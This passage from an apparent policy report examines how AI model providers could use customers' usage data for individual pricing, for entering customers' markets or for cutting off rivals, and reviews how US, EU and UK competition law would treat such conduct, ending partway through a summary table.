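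Public anger also limits individual pricing, mostly where people can compare prices. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in 2016, 72% leaned towards banning online shops from adjusting prices using data about the visitor. More than 80% thought the practice unfair, and about 65% still objected when the survey described it as a discount. In a second survey, people mostly accepted quantity discounts, which most resemble AI providers' volume pricing. Instacart dropped its price tests within weeks of volunteers comparing screenshots of their prices. An AI provider that charged companies different prices under private contracts would face a similar reaction only if the terms leaked.

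## Can a provider use its customers' data to watch and enter their markets?

A provider can learn a great deal about its customers' markets from their usage, and companies in other industries have used similar data. In the best-documented case, the European Commission preliminarily found that Amazon's retail arm used the sales records of independent sellers it competed with. AI providers have launched products that compete with their customers' products and have cut off some customers. Published accounts explain most of those decisions without reference to usage data, but outsiders would struggle to find out whether it played a part.

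### From usage to market knowledge

If the imaginary claims start-up charges insurers by the claim, its provider can track the start-up's sales daily by counting requests, while the start-up's investors may wait for quarterly accounts. Token volume is a less reliable guide because it would rise if the start-up switched to one of Anthropic's newer models, which split text into more tokens, even if it handled no more claims.

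Task labels let a provider observe a whole market, not just one company. Suppose a provider's classifiers identify 60 customers that sell insurance software. Twenty launched tools that draft letters to claimants, and most stopped sending requests within three months. Eight launched tools that read medical bills, and their traffic doubled. The 28 companies' marketing pages would look similar to a rival, but a newcomer with the usage data would know which product to build without having paid for the failed experiments.

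A provider can infer which rivals are gaining customers from drops in its own customers' usage. If 40 of the 60 companies halve their requests in the week Google releases a new model, Google has probably won the business. But the provider sees only the drop, and some of the companies may have moved to an open-weight model. A coding agent can give the provider more evidence, because the software it edits may contain calls to another provider's API. A provider has no such data on companies that never used it, so a small provider's view of the market is incomplete.

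### What a provider could do with the knowledge

Customers are most likely to fear that a provider will use their data to build a competing product. To do so, it would want task labels or customer content, not just billing totals.

Growth figures alone would help a provider choose which companies to buy or invest in. OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, according to *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). In October 2023 the fund also led an $8 million funding round for the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. A fund like this could check a start-up's growth claims against the provider's own records. Ramzanali and Rajan object that owning a stake in Harvey gives OpenAI a reason to favour it over other legal start-ups, but they don't allege that OpenAI has used its records in this way.

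A provider could also cut off a rival, and usage records would show how heavily the rival relied on the provider's model. It could trade shares on what it learned, for example if a listed retailer's customer-service traffic collapsed a month before its results. Or it could pass the information to an investor or someone else.

### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. *Cases AT.40462* (2022), the European Commission decision that closed an investigation opened in July 2019, gives the fullest account of how Amazon used those sellers' data. Amazon's retail arm had real-time access to every seller's revenue, transaction prices, shipments, refunds and page visits, while sellers could see such figures only for their own products.

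Software made most of Amazon's retail decisions. The Commission preliminarily found that sellers' private data fed into four kinds:

- which products to start or stop selling
- what prices to set
- how much stock to order
- which sellers, wholesalers or manufacturers to approach as direct suppliers.

Amazon's internal policy limited staff to the confidential information they needed for their jobs, but every employee in the retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system that held individual sellers' data. Amazon's software typically used totals, such as sales by product category or brand, rather than one seller's figures. The totals still worried the Commission because Amazon could calculate them at whatever level of detail suited a particular decision.

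Amazon disputed the findings, and in December 2022 the Commission closed the case by making a set of Amazon's promises legally binding, without deciding whether the company had broken the law. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *EU Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022), for five years Amazon may not use non-public data about independent sellers' activities, or data derived from them, in its retail business. The ban covers individual and aggregate data, use by staff and by software, and both branded goods and Amazon's private-label products. An independent trustee monitors compliance. AI providers promise much less in their contracts, which mainly protect customer content and leave the providers largely free to use metadata and labels.

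Two studies of which products Amazon chose to sell reach different conclusions about the harm to sellers. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered in June 2013. By April 2014 Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It favoured products that sold well and had good reviews, and tended to avoid those that required sellers to answer many customer questions. Sellers who faced this new competition then cut their range on the site by about 24% relative to other sellers. Buyers gained, mainly from free shipping.

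Zhu and Liu took their data from Amazon's public web pages, so a rival retailer could have drawn up a similar list of products to target. They acknowledge that Amazon might have chosen its products independently of its sellers, though they think a coincidence is unlikely. Their results show that Amazon began selling products that had already succeeded for its sellers, but not that it needed private data to find them.

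*Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues, 2022) uses Amazon's sales records for home and kitchen goods in Germany from 2016 to 2021. Amazon supplied the data and paid the researchers for their time, but had no role in the analysis. They found no effect on independent sellers' total revenue from an existing product in the 40 weeks after Amazon began selling it. Amazon's own brands earned only 0.3% of the department's revenue. Crawford and colleagues conclude that Amazon's entry slightly expanded the market rather than taking sellers' business, although they found cause and effect hard to establish. Their analysis could not test whether Amazon used individual sellers' records, because it combined data across sellers.

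### Facebook's Onavo app and Bloomberg's terminals

Facebook bought Onavo, an Israeli software company, in 2013. Onavo offered a free app that promised to protect people's data by sending their phones' internet traffic through its servers. That traffic showed which other apps people used and how often. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook used this information to track rivals such as Snapchat.

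In December 2018, a British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook documents with Onavo charts from 2013 that compared the reach of competing apps, including WhatsApp. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014 for about $19 billion. The charts show that Facebook was watching WhatsApp closely before the purchase, but it might have bought WhatsApp even without the Onavo data, since the app's rapid growth was public knowledge.

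Facebook withdrew Onavo's app from Apple's App Store in 2018, after Apple objected to its data collection, and shut it down the following year. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two of the company's subsidiaries to pay A$20 million in total for misleading users about how the company used their data. Facebook could use Onavo to track apps whose makers had no dealings with it. An AI provider ordinarily has data only on the companies that send it requests, though that data is often more detailed.

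Bloomberg sells financial data through terminals that banks and traders use all day, and it also runs a news service. In May 2013 it emerged that its reporters could see when clients had last logged on, how often they used broad categories of functions, and what they had asked the help desk. Reporters could not see clients' trades or which securities clients looked up. Goldman Sachs had complained after a reporter asked whether one of its partners had left and mentioned that the partner had not logged on for a while. Bloomberg's editor-in-chief apologised, and the company ended reporters' access.

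The Bloomberg reporter needed only a login date to guess at a personnel change the bank had not announced. AI providers hold similar records and could often tell that a project had ended when its requests stopped. Bloomberg's reporters had apparently had this access for years before a client complained, which suggests that customers can go a long time without knowing what a supplier's staff can see.

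### When a ban on using the data helps innovation

Copying a successful product can bring prices down, but companies that expect to be copied may not develop new ones. *Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2022) shows that banning platforms from using private sales data can either encourage or discourage innovation.

In one model, an entrepreneur decides whether to pay for developing a product before knowing how well it will sell. The platform sees demand as soon as the product is on sale and can pay a fixed cost to copy it. It announces its copying policy in advance. It has a reason to limit copying, because it earns money from every product on its site and entrepreneurs who expect to lose their profits won't develop any.

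With full access to sales data, the platform immediately copies only the best sellers, because a copy costs the same to make whether the product is a hit or a flop. If it is banned from using that data, it has to decide what to copy without knowing which products are hits.

Suppose an average product earns its developer $10 million if the platform doesn't copy it and $2 million if it does. The platform earns $2 million in commission, and a copy brings in another $5 million but costs $2 million to make. All these amounts except the cost of the copy are proportional to demand. Development costs range from $2 million to $10 million, and the share of developers with costs below *k* million dollars is 1 − ((10 − *k*)/8)².

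Two hypothetical markets have the same average demand. In the first, 10% of products are hits that sell eight times the average, and the rest sell less than a quarter of the average. In the second, 20% of products sell 50% more than average, and the rest sell 12.5% less.

| Market | May the platform use sales data? | Developer's expected profit before development costs | Entrepreneurs who go ahead |
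|---|---|---|---|
| A few big hits | Yes | $6.4 million | 79% |
| Mostly middling products | Yes | $7.1 million | 87% |
| Either market | No | $6.8 million | 84% |

In the market with big hits, a ban on using the data increases innovation. When the platform copies a hit, it gains 59 cents for every dollar the developer loses. When it copies without knowing which products are hits, it gains only 38 cents, so it copies less aggressively.

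In the middling market, a ban reduces innovation because the platform takes more of developers' profits than it does with the data. With data, the platform copies all the better products, which account for 30% of demand, but few of the weaker ones, which yield only 34 cents for each dollar the developer loses. Under a ban, it can't tell the two apart, so a copy yields 38 cents on average, which makes further copying more attractive.

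Madsen and Vellodi call the first kind of market "experimental" and the second "incremental". New AI applications seem closer to experimental markets, since a few successes probably earn most of the money. That would favour a ban.

The result that a ban can backfire also depends on copying being profitable on average even without private data. If a provider would build insurance software only after seeing private data that showed customers were buying it, a ban would stop the copying and could only help innovation. A ban has less effect when public information already shows which products are succeeding.

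The platform must also keep its promise about how much it will copy. Madsen and Vellodi suggest that announcing a fixed budget for copying would be enough. The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts contain no such commitment. Without one, a provider has a reason to copy more once its customers have paid to develop their products.

A regulator could also delay the platform's access to data instead of banning it, which Madsen and Vellodi call a "data patent". A long enough delay always encourages more innovation than a permanent ban, and under fairly mild conditions a short delay encourages more than unrestricted access. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that flexible rules on timing and content can always make regulation more effective. AI providers' retention limits work the opposite way, because the provider has access to customer content immediately and loses it later.

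### AI products that compete with customers

Coding is the clearest case of a provider entering its customers' market. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when Cursor was one of its best customers and ran largely on its models. By March 2026, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares.

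Anthropic could see how quickly Cursor's requests were growing and, within the limits of its contract, processed their content. But it had public reasons to enter Cursor's market. Copilot had been on sale for years, programmers already used Claude directly to write code, and Anthropic's published Clio research, based on its own chat users' data, had shown how often people used Claude.ai to build applications. Private data from Cursor might have helped Anthropic design its own product, for instance by showing which kinds of request failed most often. Neither Brookings nor Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic used it that way.

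In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, mostly as plugins for Claude Cowork, its application for office tasks. Shares of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised software and information to professionals, fell sharply. Brookings thinks the sell-off was probably an overreaction, since law firms and banks will still want an outside supplier to check software they depend on. The fall shows that investors expected competition, but it is not evidence of where Anthropic got the idea. Anthropic could have got it without customer data, because law and finance are large industries full of repetitive work on documents, and companies such as Harvey had already shown that lawyers would pay for AI.

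Ramzanali and Rajan list using customer data to copy products among the harms that could emerge in AI, based on what has happened in neighbouring markets, but they give no AI example. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because much of the evidence about Amazon came from answers and internal documents that the Commission had the power to demand. The Commission had been sending Amazon questions since at least 2016.

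### Cutting off a rival

Windsurf made a coding tool that used a version of Claude as its default model. By April 2025 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. In early May, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending the company's direct access to Claude models.

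Anthropic gave two explanations for cutting off Windsurf. A spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic could have made that decision from press reports alone. Usage records would have shown how much computing power the cut-off would free and how much Windsurf relied on Claude, but neither explanation suggests that they prompted it. Ramzanali and Rajan point to competition as another possible motive, because Windsurf was also a rival to Claude Code.

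The cut-off frustrated some users, who left Windsurf for its competitors at a critical moment for the company. The sale to OpenAI fell through. Google then paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought over Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, still with a default based on Claude. Its survival supports Brookings' view that a cut-off may fail to eliminate a rival while other good models are available, including low-cost open-weight ones.

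Usage data is more likely to have played a part in Anthropic's next cut-off. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. Brookings describes OpenAI connecting Claude to internal tools to compare its coding, writing and safety with those of OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's records could have shown this use, but Brookings does not say how Anthropic knew, and it may have learned of the tests another way.

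In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, the company behind the Grok models, from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer. According to Brookings, xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its own model. To block xAI, Anthropic or Cursor had to work out which requests came from it. Neither Brookings nor Ramzanali and Rajan say which company identified xAI, or whether Anthropic examined what xAI's staff were asking Claude to do.

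Anthropic bans customers from using its services to build competing products, and it can't easily enforce that rule without monitoring what they are building. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would stop providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers.

### What AI developers' cloud partners can see

AI developers are also customers, because they rent computing power from cloud companies that build their own AI models. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships.

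The staff had access to internal documents but had to redact much of them. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its AI partner had, including figures for the partner's own API. It also viewed weekly revenue trends and customer updates. At least one partnership contract required the AI developer to share financial and performance information. A cloud company would normally know how much a developer's models earned on its platform because it handles the billing, but the partnerships could also show it the developer's direct sales and sales through rival clouds.

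Cloud companies got more than sales information from these partnerships. One called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure, which would help it decide where to build data centres and what to put in them. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company could work inside the other.

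In a summary of the report, the FTC said cloud companies could use such information to develop models and applications that compete with their partners'. This is a documented case of suppliers obtaining sensitive information about AI companies they also compete with. Much of the information came through investment agreements rather than from observing how the developers used the cloud, and the developers had agreed to share it. The developers' customers, whose spending makes up the revenue figures, had not necessarily agreed.

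The FTC staff did not assess how the partnerships affected competition, which they said would require evidence from other companies. Ferguson and a fellow commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The FTC also left open how the cloud companies share information between their AI teams, investment divisions and cloud businesses, so an outsider can't tell whether the people who saw a partner's weekly revenue were also planning the products that would compete with it.

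## What does competition law allow?

In the United States and Europe, a provider can usually charge one customer more than another, even if it set the higher price by studying that customer's usage. Competition law intervenes mainly when the provider dominates its market, breaks a promise about data, or uses the data to compete with the customer.

Suppose the claims start-up has a negotiated contract and sends 5 million requests a year at 2.2 cents each, or $110,000 a year. Its provider notices that the start-up's volume keeps growing and never dips when rival providers release new models, and concludes that the start-up is unlikely to leave. At renewal, the provider asks for 2.64 cents per request, which adds $22,000 a year. A competing start-up with the same volume, which sends some of its work to other providers, still pays 2.2 cents.

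### High and unequal prices in the United States

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolisation and agreements that restrain trade. A seller that raises a price on its own has made no agreement, so only the ban on monopolisation could apply. That ban concerns how a company gets or keeps a monopoly, not what it charges. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court described monopoly prices as an important part of the free market, because the hope of charging them encourages companies to take risks.

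The provider may not have a monopoly. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand suggested that a 90% market share is enough for a monopoly, 60% is doubtful and 33% is too little, and courts still use similar thresholds. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40% of enterprise spending on models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Anthropic's share may be larger now, since it sold more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year.

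The start-up could argue that the relevant market is much smaller, because a customer that has built its product around one model can't easily buy another. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1992, in a case about Kodak, which had restricted the supply of spare parts to independent repair firms after customers had already bought its expensive photocopiers. But later courts have mostly confined the ruling to sellers that change their policy after customers are locked in. Anthropic's terms already let it change prices with 30 days' notice, so its customers would struggle to claim that an increase took them by surprise. Kodak had also shut out competing repair firms, whereas the start-up's provider has only raised a price.

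The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 seems more promising at first. Congress passed it to protect small shops from chain stores that could get lower prices from the same suppliers. It prohibits a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for goods "of like grade and quality" when this may harm competition. The two claims start-ups compete with each other and buy the same thing.

However, the act covers only "commodities", which courts interpret as physical goods. They have excluded services such as mobile phone plans and television advertising, and API access looks much more like these than like a physical good. A customer could argue that tokens resemble electricity, which some courts have treated as a commodity, because both are metered and used up. No court appears to have ruled on whether the act covers access to AI models.

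Even if the act applied, the provider could defend itself by showing that the price difference reflected a difference in cost, or that it had matched a rival's offer to the other start-up. In this example, the other start-up quite likely pays less because of a rival's offer.

Some state laws are broader. California's Unfair Practices Act prohibits secret rebates and unearned discounts that injure a competitor and tend to destroy competition, and this provision is not limited to goods. A private discount for the other start-up might violate it if the discount threatened to drive the first one out of business, but that would be hard to prove at $22,000 a year.

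### Refusing to sell

American law also gives providers wide freedom to refuse a customer. In *Trinko*, a New York law firm that was an AT&T customer complained that Verizon was filling rivals' orders for access to its telephone network slowly to drive away their customers. Telecoms law required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not separately require it to do so.

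The Court left a narrow exception based on a 1985 case about ski resorts. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. Giving up these profitable sales suggested that it expected to gain more from weakening the rival. In *Trinko*, the Court placed this case at or near the outer limit of liability.

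Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf resembles Aspen Skiing's conduct more than Verizon's, because Anthropic had chosen to sell to Windsurf and sells the same access to the public at published prices. But to win a case, Windsurf would still have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power and had sacrificed profit to hurt a rival. Anthropic said it was short of capacity. If so, it could sell the same computing power to someone else, and might not have sacrificed any profit.

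A federal judge applied these principles to APIs in 2021, in the FTC's suit accusing Facebook of cutting off rival apps. He held that Facebook could lawfully adopt a general policy of denying competitors access to its APIs. He left open whether withdrawing access from particular apps that already had it was illegal, but Facebook had done that in 2013, too long before the suit for that claim to proceed.

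A provider can squeeze a rival on price instead of cutting it off. Suppose a coding tool pays Anthropic 50 cents a job at API rates, and its typical user runs 100 jobs a month. The tool has to charge that user more than $50 a month to cover its costs, while Claude Pro would cost the same user $20 if the plan's limits allow that many jobs. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected claims of this kind. If the supplier has no antitrust duty to sell to the rival, its wholesale price can't be illegally high, and its retail price is illegal only if it meets the strict test for predatory pricing, which requires, among other things, a price below cost.

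### What the FTC can add

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and unfair or deceptive practices. The ban on unfair methods of competition can cover conduct that doesn't violate the Sherman Act, so it might apply to a provider that is powerful but not a monopolist. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the start-up could complain to the agency but could not sue under it.

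Courts have been reluctant to let the FTC use this power on its own. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), a critical paper from a business lobby, appeals courts overturned three such decisions between 1980 and 1984. The courts objected that the agency had not drawn a clear line between proper and improper conduct, and that businesses could not tell how to comply.

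One of those cases resembles the start-up's. The publisher of a guide to airline schedules listed small commuter airlines' flights less favourably than larger airlines' flights, and the FTC ruled that this distorted competition between them. The court disagreed, partly because the publisher was not an airline and had nothing to gain from favouring one. A provider could make the same defence if it only sold models, but not if it also sold claims software.

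In January 2024, staff from the FTC's technology, competition and consumer protection offices applied Section 5 to AI providers in a blog post, *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*. The post covers "model-as-a-service" companies, which host models and sell access to them. The staff warned that a host may learn a customer's "scale and precise growth trajectories" through its API, and may also receive the customer's internal documents and its users' data.

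The warning covers several kinds of conduct:

- A company that breaks a promise about data may be liable wherever it made the promise, including in advertising, terms of service or an online marketplace. Secretly using customers' data to train models is one example.
- Quietly changing the terms, or burying a disclosure in fine print or behind links, can also break the law.
- Leaving out a fact can be as serious as a false promise if it would affect a customer's decision to buy, such as how the company collects and uses customers' data.
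- Taking business customers' "competitively significant information" may be an unfair method of competition.

The last point matters most for market surveillance because it doesn't depend on a broken promise, and a supplier could take such information without training a model on it. The post also notes that the FTC has ordered companies to delete models and algorithms that they built with unlawfully obtained consumer data. *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies to coordinate their privacy promises across departments.

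The omission point is the most useful in the start-up's case. A company choosing a provider would probably want to know that its own usage records will help set its renewal price. If the provider's sales pages implied that it used data only to run the service, the FTC could argue that the price rise resulted from deception. The FTC's case would be much weaker if the contract openly reserved the right to use metadata commercially.

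The warning was still on the agency's website in July 2026, after two rounds of deletions under the new leadership. Common Dreams reported that the FTC removed four years of business guidance posts in March 2025, and Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported that autumn that the agency had also removed at least three posts on AI. The agency's 2022 policy statement on unfair methods of competition, which the post cites, was also still in effect in April 2026, although the Chamber of Commerce doubts that the current commissioners agree with it.

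The warning in the 2024 post still stands as a published view, but it never had the force of a rule. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement*, which withdrew a 2021 statement on health apps, says that guidance generally creates "neither substantive rights nor binding obligations". A company that ignored the post would break the law only if a court found that its conduct violated Section 5 itself.

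Some FTC commissioners want to use Section 5 more. In September 2026 Mark Meador argued that the agency had favoured easy cases and should use the law to tackle new market practices (Keith, 2026, *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*). By then the Supreme Court had let the president dismiss commissioners at will, which gives the White House more influence over which cases the agency brings. *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5 Enforcement*, written by lawyers for Law360, expects continued scrutiny of technology companies.

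### Dominant companies in the European Union

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Unlike the Sherman Act, it lists unequal treatment as a possible abuse. Under point (c), a dominant company may not apply "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" if this puts some of its customers at a competitive disadvantage. The article covers services as well as goods.

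EU law also sets a lower threshold for market power. The Court of Justice presumes dominance at a market share of 50%, and the Commission has generally considered it unlikely below 40%. A provider with 40% of the market could therefore be found dominant, depending on how easily its customers can switch.

The start-up would still have to show more than a higher price. In a 2018 case, the Portuguese television company MEO complained that an organisation collecting royalties for performers charged it more than its rival. The Court held that unequal prices are not enough, and that the authority has to examine whether the difference tends to distort competition between the customers, taking into account how large it is, how long it lasts and each side's bargaining power. The Court also observed that a supplier that doesn't compete with its customers usually has no interest in driving one of them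 out of the market.

The start-up would probably lose, because an extra 0.44 cents per request barely affects its costs. A coding company that spends most of its revenue on tokens would have a much better case, especially against a provider with its own coding tool.

EU law is also stricter about squeezes and refusals. In 2011 the Court held that a dominant company can break the law by leaving rivals too small a margin between its wholesale and retail prices, even if it had no legal duty to sell to them. In 2025 it ruled against Google, which had refused to make a car-charging app compatible with Android Auto. It said a dominant company that opens its platform to outside developers may need an objective reason to exclude one, even if the app could survive without access. If Anthropic is dominant, both rulings would help a European rival of Claude Code more than *Trinko* or *linkLine* would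 help an American one.

### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for a particular service, and the Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm in each case. Article 6(2) prohibits a gatekeeper from using non-public data from its business users, or from their customers, to compete with those business users, which is almost exactly the conduct in the Amazon marketplace case.

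The definition of data covers individual and aggregate data, including anything the gatekeeper can infer from its users' commercial activity. Request volumes and task labels would therefore count.

Until December 2026 no cloud service was subject to the DMA. A service normally qualifies by having at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, but cloud companies sell mostly through business contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure anyway. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gave its provisional view that it should designate both, and described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as a "decisive factor" in customers'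 choice of cloud.

On December 8, 2026, the European Commission confirmed that view in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, so the duties should take effect in June 2027. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover. Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud (Faisal, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, 2026).

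The designation should protect customers who buy models through Amazon Bedrock, if the Commission treats Bedrock as part of AWS. Amazon would not be allowed to launch its own claims software based on the start-up's request volumes. The same rule might protect Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also cloud customers. It is less likely to cover the revenue figures that AI developers share under investment agreements, because those figures don't come from using the cloud service.

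The designation leaves large gaps for AI customers. It covers Amazon and Microsoft, so it does not restrict what Anthropic does with data from its own API. No AI developer appears to be a gatekeeper for its models. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026, but under the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and audits rather than fair treatment of business customers. That designation applies to ChatGPT as a search engine, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

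The DMA also does not stop a cloud company from raising one customer's price. It requires fair and non-discriminatory terms from app stores, search engines and social networks, but not from cloud services. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, observes that few of the DMA's articles were written with cloud in mind. She singles out the duties to let users switch between software services and move their data continuously, which would make the start-up's threat to leave more credible.

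The rules may still change. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a third investigation, still open in December, covers cloud customers' access to data, product bundling and unbalanced contract terms. The campaign group Open Markets Institute wants the Commission to rewrite the duties to fit cloud companies and to investigate Google Cloud.

### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, bars a company that holds a user's data from using them to learn about the user's economic situation, assets or production methods in a way that could undermine the user's commercial position. This ban seems to fit the start-up's case, since raising a price because the data show a customer can't leave might well violate it.

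But this ban covers only connected products, such as tractors and factory machines, and the digital services that make them work. It would stop a tractor manufacturer from using a farmer's harvest data to set the price of spare parts. It doesn't cover an AI provider selling tokens to a software company.

Another part of the act applies to contracts between businesses more generally. If one company imposes a term that lets it use another's data in a way that seriously harms the other's legitimate interests, the act presumes the term is unfair, and unfair terms are not binding. A customer could use this rule against a broad metadata clause that it had tried and failed to negotiate. It could not use the rule to challenge the price, because the act's unfairness test does not cover whether a price is adequate.

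The act may help the start-up most by making it easier to leave its provider. As adopted, it lets providers of cloud-type services require no more than two months' notice before a customer switches, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. A hosted AI model probably counts as such a service. Customers would still have to test a new model and rewrite their prompts, which for many is the larger obstacle.

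### The United Kingdom

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" under a 2024 law on digital markets. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* describes the EU's approach to cloud as an echo of the CMA's.

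The DMA sets a fixed list of duties, whereas under the British law the CMA designates a company for a particular activity and then writes requirements for it. These requirements can stop a company from applying discriminatory terms, favouring its own products or using data unfairly, so a requirement could in principle prohibit the start-up's price rise. Much depends on the scope of the designation. When the CMA designated Google's search service in October 2025, for example, it included the AI answers in search results but left out the Gemini assistant.

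Without a designation, the start-up would have to rely on Britain's general ban on abuse of dominance, which closely follows Article 102.

### When one provider serves rival firms

A provider can also affect the prices its customers charge. Competitors can't lawfully agree on prices, and they normally hide their plans from each other. If they all give those plans to the same provider, it could coordinate their prices without the companies contacting each other directly.

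RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords supplied private data on their leases and that the software used the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. A landlord who raises the rent normally risks losing tenants to the building next door. That risk shrinks if the neighbour's recommendations come from the same software, using the same private data.

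Under a settlement the government proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' non-public data to generate recommendations. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing or pay a fine. In a separate suit by renters, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay about $141 million.

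A provider that keeps each customer's content separate does not do what RealPage allegedly did. If ten insurers use Claude to set premiums and Anthropic trains no model on their data, none learns anything from the others' prompts. The risk rises when customers allow training. A retailer that sends next season's price list to Meta's cheap contributor tier lets Meta train future models on it, and competitors may use those models. The RealPage settlement would allow training on such data after 12 months, but it doesn't bind Meta.

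Ten insurers might also end up with similar prices simply because they gave the same model similar instructions. American law does little to restrict that. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because the hotels had not pooled their confidential data through it or agreed to follow its recommendations. Customers could still pay more, but the Sherman Act requires an agreement that restrains trade. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further and prohibits companies from coercing others into adopting prices recommended by a shared algorithm.

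### A neutrality rule for AI models

A proposal by Ramzanali and Rajan for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, would apply directly to the start-up's case. It would prohibit providers that sell access through an API from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. The comparison would include the provider's own products and those of companies in which it has a stake. Providers could still sell different tiers at different prices, refuse unlawful uses, and act against fraud and security risks. The draft law would also require transparency and ban practices such as penalising customers for using several models.

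Ramzanali and Rajan borrow the idea from older industries. English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers on equal terms since at least the fourteenth century, and American law later placed similar duties on railways, telephone companies and banks. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that AI providers are in a similar position towards the start-ups that depend on them. They also note that, as the FTC found, a cloud company has already given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve its partner, a large AI developer.

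Critics of such rules argue that no provider stays ahead long enough to exploit its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan respond that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has market power for a few months before the next replaces it. A few months may be enough to ruin a start-up. The serial monopoly argument is stronger for a sudden cut-off than for a gradual price rise, which customers can often wait out.

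Brookings supports the rule but thinks the availability of other models already limits the harm. That protection could fail if all the leading providers enforced their restrictions on competing uses against the same company.

An equal-price rule may also make providers less willing to give discounts, as O'Brien's work on bargaining suggests. Publishing contract prices could make this worse by showing providers what their rivals charge. When Denmark's competition authority began publishing actual prices for ready-mixed concrete in 1993, average prices rose by 15–20% within a year.

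The rule's effect would depend largely on which customers count as similar. The two claims start-ups buy the same volume on the same terms, so the provider would have to justify the 20% price difference. If it said the start-up paying less had a better offer from a rival, a regulator would have to decide whether bargaining power is a reasonable ground for charging less. A customer ten times as large would probably not count as similar, so the rule would still allow most volume discounts.

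Ramzanali and Rajan see four ways to introduce neutrality: a law passed by Congress, an FTC regulation, a court order in an antitrust case, or a voluntary agreement. They prefer a law, which Brookings considers unlikely for now. An FTC regulation has become harder to introduce since 2024, when a federal judge in Texas struck down the agency's ban on non-compete agreements and held that it had no power to make such rules about unfair competition.

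### The price rise under each rule

The table applies the rules to the start-up's 20% increase, and then to the same increase from a provider that also sells claims software.

| Rule | Provider only sells models | Provider also sells claims software |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act | Lawful | Lawful in nearly all cases |
| Robinson-Patman Act | Probably doesn't apply to API access | Probably doesn't apply to API access |
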